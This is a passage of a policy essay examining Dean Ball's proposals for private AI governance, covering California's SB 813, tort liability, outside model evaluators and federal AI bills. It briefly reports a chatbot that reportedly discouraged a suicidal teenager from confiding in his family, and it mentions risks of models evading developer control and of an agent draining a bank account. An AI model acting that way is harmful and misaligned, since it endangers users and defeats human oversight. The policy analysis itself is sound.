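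Their version also better addresses a reader's objection to Ball's Mars analogy, that some rules exist to prevent deaths and cannot wait. Ball can reply that his scheme is meant to act before harm occurs, and that private bodies might start work sooner than a new agency could. But joining is optional, so a developer with a dangerous model and little fear of lawsuits could stay out, and nobody in the scheme would have the power to inspect it.

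### What California did with the idea

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in early 2025, was the first bill to attempt private AI governance, according to The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Content Engine LLC's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*.

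The March 2025 text of SB 813 required the attorney general to license private bodies, whose certificates would protect companies from lawsuits. This protection was much wider than in Ball's scheme. Anyone sued over a certified product, including a business that used it, could escape liability unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Ball's scheme would not allow this, because it leaves self-driving cars to existing law and protects only developers.

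The staff also object that, under both versions, a certified developer has little financial reason to look for dangers the certifier did not ask about. Ball's yearly audits and his exception for gross negligence keep some pressure on developers. If the private standard is stricter than what a court would demand, the public may gain more from the standard than it loses from the safe harbour. But audits mostly cover dangers that somebody has already thought of, while a developer liable for any foreseeable harm has a reason to keep looking between audits.

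Ball had offered weaker forms of protection in case legislators objected to the full version. One would limit the safe harbour to incidents causing less than, for example, $500 million in damage. Another would replace it with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. He expected some companies would not bother to join on those terms.

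The bill's opponents objected to it for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider a company's compliance with a good private standard, and argued that victims should not lose their cases because a certifier had set a bad one. Business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the industry was excluded from the private bodies. Reason Foundation was friendlier to the bill. In *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, it praised the voluntary approach but warned legislators not to decide too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

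McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a presumption of care in April 2025, and later drafts dropped the presumption too. Drafts from 2026 included an AI standards commission, but the final bill did not. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2026, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the bill's final text, which gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If a company does and somebody later sues it, the audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case. Larkspur's pensioners could still take the company to court, and Larkspur could show the jury its audit.

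California kept Ball's state-approved private assessors but removed the reward for using them. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet had already complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked clear incentives. The Judiciary Committee's staff had thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough, and Ball also expects a good reputation to be very valuable to AI companies. California will not have evidence on this for some time because its agency has not yet chosen the criteria.

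Illinois requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Both measures address the Mars objection better than an optional certificate does, because a developer cannot avoid inspection by declining to join. The federal bill also resembles what Hadfield and Clark proposed, with private inspectors, public licensing and mandatory participation.

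### Fathom and OpenAI

Ball opened *On Private Governance* by announcing a consulting role at Fathom. When Fathom sponsored SB 813, it estimated that only a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers and named itself as one. Ball was therefore working with an organisation that hoped to hold the kind of licence he was recommending. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI, a company that his safe harbour would protect. A month later the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to business, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

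Ball disclosed the Fathom role in the essay and on the first page of the framework paper. He told readers that he had long been thinking about private governance, and that none of his affiliations would change his duty to tell them honestly what he thought. He wrote the paper more than a year before he joined OpenAI, and he has since promised to keep an independent public voice there. OpenAI's position also does not easily fit the simplest version of the charge. The company supported the final California law, which gave it no safe harbour, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

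Ball still has a conflict of interest. He asks readers to accept his judgement that trusting the AI field is a risk worth taking, and they may reasonably give that judgement less weight because the field employs him. They can assess his arguments about licences and lawsuits regardless of who made them.

### Outside evaluators in practice

Outside experts already test frontier models without a scheme like Ball's. METR, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's.

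Anthropic wants the law to require such testing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposal Anthropic released in June 2026 would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish a review, including an assessment of whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. It would have to keep trade secrets such as a model's design confidential, but could otherwise publish its concerns. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block the release of unsafe models.

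As in Ball's scheme, private experts do the checking, and a developer may have several. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI received a safe harbour in return. This is some evidence that Ball overestimated how much government would need to offer, at least to the largest developers, although a voluntary test commits a company to much less than certification would.

Voluntary testing lacks the public half of Ball's scheme. No commission licenses the evaluators, they do not certify companies against a common standard, and a bad report does not by itself bring a legal penalty. The developer also chooses its evaluators, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, as would certifiers competing for customers. In its proposal, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, and possibly a licensing system, which would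 bring voluntary testing closer to Ball's scheme.

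## Courts and the work Ball leaves to government

Certifiers and outside evaluators may prevent some harm from AI, but they don't compensate people for the harm that still happens. Ball relies for that on the common law, which judges make case by case, and especially on tort liability. In an essay for Big Think, he gives the example of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after conversations in which an OpenAI chatbot reportedly discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents could sue OpenAI even though no legislature had passed a law about such conduct, because anyone who releases a potentially dangerous technology already owes the public reasonable care.

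Ball thinks liability lawsuits are a good way to handle harms from AI in the near to medium term, because nobody yet knows how large the risks are. Courts deal with injuries that have already happened, while legislators have to guess at them. He also expects the standard of care to rise with the technology. Once an AI tool diagnoses a disease better than doctors can, a doctor who ignores it may be failing to take reasonable care, so the threat of a lawsuit could speed up the use of AI in hospitals.

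### Who builds the fence

Ball supports this view with a history of American tort law that starts before the railroads. The common law the United States inherited from Britain put newcomers at a disadvantage. Merchants could sometimes sue a competitor for opening a business nearby, and landowners could sue a neighbour for using land in a way that was not "natural".

When trains began hitting livestock, most precedents would have required the railroads to fence their tracks, but courts in the Northern states decided that the country needed railroads quickly and left the fencing to the farmers. They also relaxed an old rule that made carriers pay for any damage to a customer's goods, however careful the carrier had been. Passengers now had to protect their own cargo against the usual bumps. The scholar Howard Schweber calls this "the duty to get out of the way". He also traces the universal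 duty of reasonable care largely to these years. Earlier duties had depended on a relationship, such as a nobleman's to a commoner, but the railroads brought together strangers who had no such relationship.

In the middle of the twentieth century, courts began to help injured customers by imposing strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay however careful it was. They did so because big manufacturers were selling goods with disclaimers that customers could not negotiate, and customers found it very hard to prove carelessness. Ball says this helped bring many parts of the liability insurance industry close to collapse. Legislatures, judges and the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes guidance for judges, later softened the system.

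This history doesn't fit well with the idea that agencies are unsuitable because they belong to the industrial age. Common law is centuries older than the factory, so an institution's age can't disqualify it. The railroad changed the rules judges applied, but judges still decided one lawsuit at a time. An agency might also keep its form and change its rules. Ball therefore needs to show that courts adapt better than agencies.

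The railroad is a risky example for that purpose. Courts could decide who should build a fence, but they could not supervise a national rail network, and expert commissions took over after disasters such as the Revere crash. Ball also concedes that the judges who favoured the railroads believed change driven by productive enterprise is good on the whole, an attitude he thinks has since fallen out of favour. Judges who distrust AI could adapt the same flexible law against it.

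### A ratchet that sometimes turns back

The main contrast Ball draws between agencies and common law is that regulation "too often functions like a one-way ratchet" that only tightens, while common law can tighten or loosen.

Airlines are a counterexample. Federal regulators had controlled fares and routes since 1938. After the economist Alfred Kahn became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, the board itself let airlines discount their fares and fly new routes. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress also freed railroads to set most of their own rates in 1980, and in 1995 it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, giving its remaining work to a smaller board. The dispute in *Chevron* also began when the EPA loosened a rule.

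Ball writes that most regimes created by statute "do not tend to reform themselves", which allows for exceptions. Congress had to complete the reform of airline and railroad regulation, which is consistent with his claim. But by Ball's account, legislatures also helped soften tort law, so it did not reform itself unaided either.

The softening also took thirty-four years, one more than Congress spent on steamboats. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the California Supreme Court held a seller strictly liable whatever its contract said. The American Law Institute moved the standard for badly designed products back towards negligence in 1998.

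The common law has the clear advantage of covering a new product from the day it goes on sale, even if no legislator has heard of it. That is a good reason to keep tort law in force while Congress debates, but it does not show that courts correct their mistakes faster than agencies do.

### Ball's change of heart

Early in 2025, Ball told much of the same history as a warning. His Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* opens with Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. The EPA considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million. Appeals cut the award to $21 million. The litigation as a whole has cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion.

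The judges and scholars behind strict liability hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete on safety and insurers would spread the cost. Ball called what followed one of the "most staggering policy failures of modern American history". He thinks the result was closer to a casino, with a few large winners and many injured people who received nothing. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and towns removed the diving boards from their swimming pools.

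In the second part, also on Hyperdimensional, he looked for ways to protect AI developers from the same treatment. Developers might accept a regulator in exchange for limits on their liability, or receive a safe harbour for following good practice. The idea he enjoyed most was a contract that AI systems would negotiate for each business customer. A developer might cover most of a florist's losses but take on much less of a hospital's risk. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims.

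One reader replied that this missed the central question, because a bystander whom an AI system injures has no contract with its developer. If the developer was careless and the law gives the bystander no claim, the bystander bears the loss. The reader added that the loss should fall on the developer, who, unlike the bystander, could have made the system safer. Ball's essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties. But the bystander would have no say in those terms and would lose the right to sue, which now gives the developer a reason to offer good terms.

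By October 2025 Ball was describing a "change of heart" about common law. In the Big Think essay, he cited the strict-liability episode, which he had earlier called a failure, as evidence that courts can correct themselves. The change had some factual basis. A week after the first part of the series, he published a correction saying that he had overlooked the 1998 revision, which is part of the softening he later counted in tort's favour. He still thinks Congress may have to "profoundly modify" liability for AI in the long run.

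Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale and has written with Ball, defends negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) more fully in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He prefers it to strict liability because a general-purpose model also benefits many people who never pay its developer. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm without crediting it for those benefits, whereas a court in a negligence case can weigh both.

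Ramakrishnan would have courts more often allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Courts would also let some victims reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness. For example, if an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account and sent the money to a stranger, the customer would not have to identify the mistake in the agent's training.

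Even with those changes, Ramakrishnan thinks relying on liability alone would create some perverse incentives. A laboratory that looks for new dangers and records what it finds may be creating evidence for the next plaintiff, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage the search, even though the public depends on laboratories to find such dangers. He concludes that rules that apply before harm occurs are "urgently required", under either government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts. Ball's private bodies might qualify as such experts, but Ramakrishnan is much less willing than Ball to wait for them.

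### When the defendant cannot pay

Ball acknowledges that tort cases take years and that tort law differs from state to state, a complaint he also makes about state AI statutes. His most serious concession is that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. It can pay for at most 5 per cent of that, and other people bear the remaining $950 billion. The threat of a lawsuit also gives it too little reason to be careful. A precaution that costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but save the company only $500 million. A company that considered only its own liability would not pay for it. Strict liability would not change this, because the company still could not pay more than it is worth.

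Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could price the risk, but Ball points out that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic risk from AI. For the long run, he suggests a collective scheme with federal support, like the one for nuclear power. For now, he turns to government, though he wants much less from it than most people who worry about catastrophes do.

### Disclosure instead of guarantees

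In April 2024 Ball attacked SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. By his account in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), developers would have had to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". He thought nobody could promise that about a general-purpose tool. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, was much narrower and relied mainly on making large developers publish their safety plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Ball called SB 53 and a similar New York bill "technically sophisticated", according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025).

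These positions are consistent, because a company can describe its precautions truthfully even if nobody can prove they work. But Ball's view of the danger had also changed. In 2024 he dismissed models that commit crimes by themselves or "escape" from data centres as "the stuff of science fiction". The bill he drafted in October 2025 requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including models that commit serious crimes with little human involvement and models that evade their developers' control.

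That bill, which he presented in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would impose two permanent duties. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what would make them stop training or withhold a model. Developers that have at least 25 million monthly users and make products children might use would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend the model to behave and must include their protections for children. Developers of models made for children would have to publish a specification whatever their size.

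Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* also declares that the tort tradition is better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure". The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the act and could use the Administrative Procedure Act to write rules on matters such as how to count users. Ball's alternative to regulation would therefore rely on an agency from 1914 and a procedure from 1946. The commission's job would be narrow, and it could not tell a company how to build a model. Even so, Ball evidently thinks an ordinary agency can handle AI when its task is clear enough.

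### A pause for the states

The same draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Ordinary consumer, civil-rights and tort law would still apply, and states could regulate how therapists or schools use AI.

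Ball fears that a large number of state laws, some badly conceived, will distract developers and hold the technology back. An earlier attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in the Senate in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball also acknowledges an objection from Charlie Bullock of LawAI that preemption works best where people agree on what the rules should be, and that they don't agree on the rules for AI.

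Another objection follows from Ball's own philosophy. He wants several private bodies to try different rules because nobody knows which are right, and fifty states could do the same. He can answer that companies choose their certifier and can leave it, while a developer serving the whole country cannot easily avoid California's laws. This answer is reasonable for laws on how to train a model, but weaker for laws on mental health, where states are responding to cases like Adam Raine's. For three years under Ball's draft, families could have relied on the courts and a published specification, but not on any new state law requiring developers to make their chatbots safer.

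### Expertise before the emergency

Ball asked more of government in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026. The Trump administration had just blocked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI had limited a new model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball thought the danger was real but the procedure was bad. Testing under an executive order was supposed to be voluntary, but in practice the order had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials in charge.

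Ball proposed turning the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and adding audits by private bodies licensed by the government. He was now willing to consider making certification compulsory for the largest laboratories. As in his earlier scheme, the audits would cover whole companies rather than single models. He and Ramakrishnan had also defended this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

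Ball would leave to government the work that only it can coordinate or that depends on secret information. Its security agencies would test models for the threats they know best, such as foreign hackers trying to break into AI laboratories. It would also help repair vulnerable software in critical infrastructure, set up screening of orders for synthetic DNA and watch for outbreaks of disease. No company can do these things for the whole country, so Ball's distrust of regulators is not a reason to keep government from doing them.

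LawAI favours "radical optionality", its term for building public capacity early so that government can act well later, whatever AI turns out to require. Ball shares the uncertainty behind this idea, but he told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should have an impulse first and the government should then respond.

Ball's account of June 2026 makes a good case for hiring experts earlier. Officials wanted a safety standard but had few people who could write one. They had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, and fired him within days. Much of the remaining staff was reportedly under orders to stop work. Ball wrote that without experts to tell them what was safe, officials would keep refusing releases. A government that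 had hired those experts in 2024 and kept them might have been better able to judge what was safe. But early spending would not have been enough, since the administration pushed out expertise it already had.

### The bills before Congress

Ball praised the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as "a giant leap" for Congress and very close to his own plan. It would have given CAISI $300 million over three years to oversee transparency and audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It would also have suspended state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework yet but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

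In July the two representatives introduced its audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, including Consumer Reports, wanted much more. In September they asked the Senate for binding standards that government would set, with states free to go further. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to write their own rules. This directly challenges Ball's plan, in which auditors would at first check each laboratory against its own safety framework. Ball calls the criticism legitimate, but replies that nobody quite knows how to write an excellent framework yet, that the leading laboratories are currently best placed to write good ones, and that time is short.

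*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Ball does not appear to have responded publicly, but his earlier essays show where he would probably agree and object.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to Ball's plan. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, though it lacks the preemption he wanted. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers but would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Clear published criteria would address part of Ball's complaint about that practice, but not his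 objection to judging companies one model at a time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, differs most from what Ball proposes. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against government standards before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, so the bystander in the reader's objection would have a claim. Most of these powers would take effect after eighteen months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

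The White House has moved faster than any of the bills, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Private auditing may therefore become general practice before Congress decides who should license the auditors.
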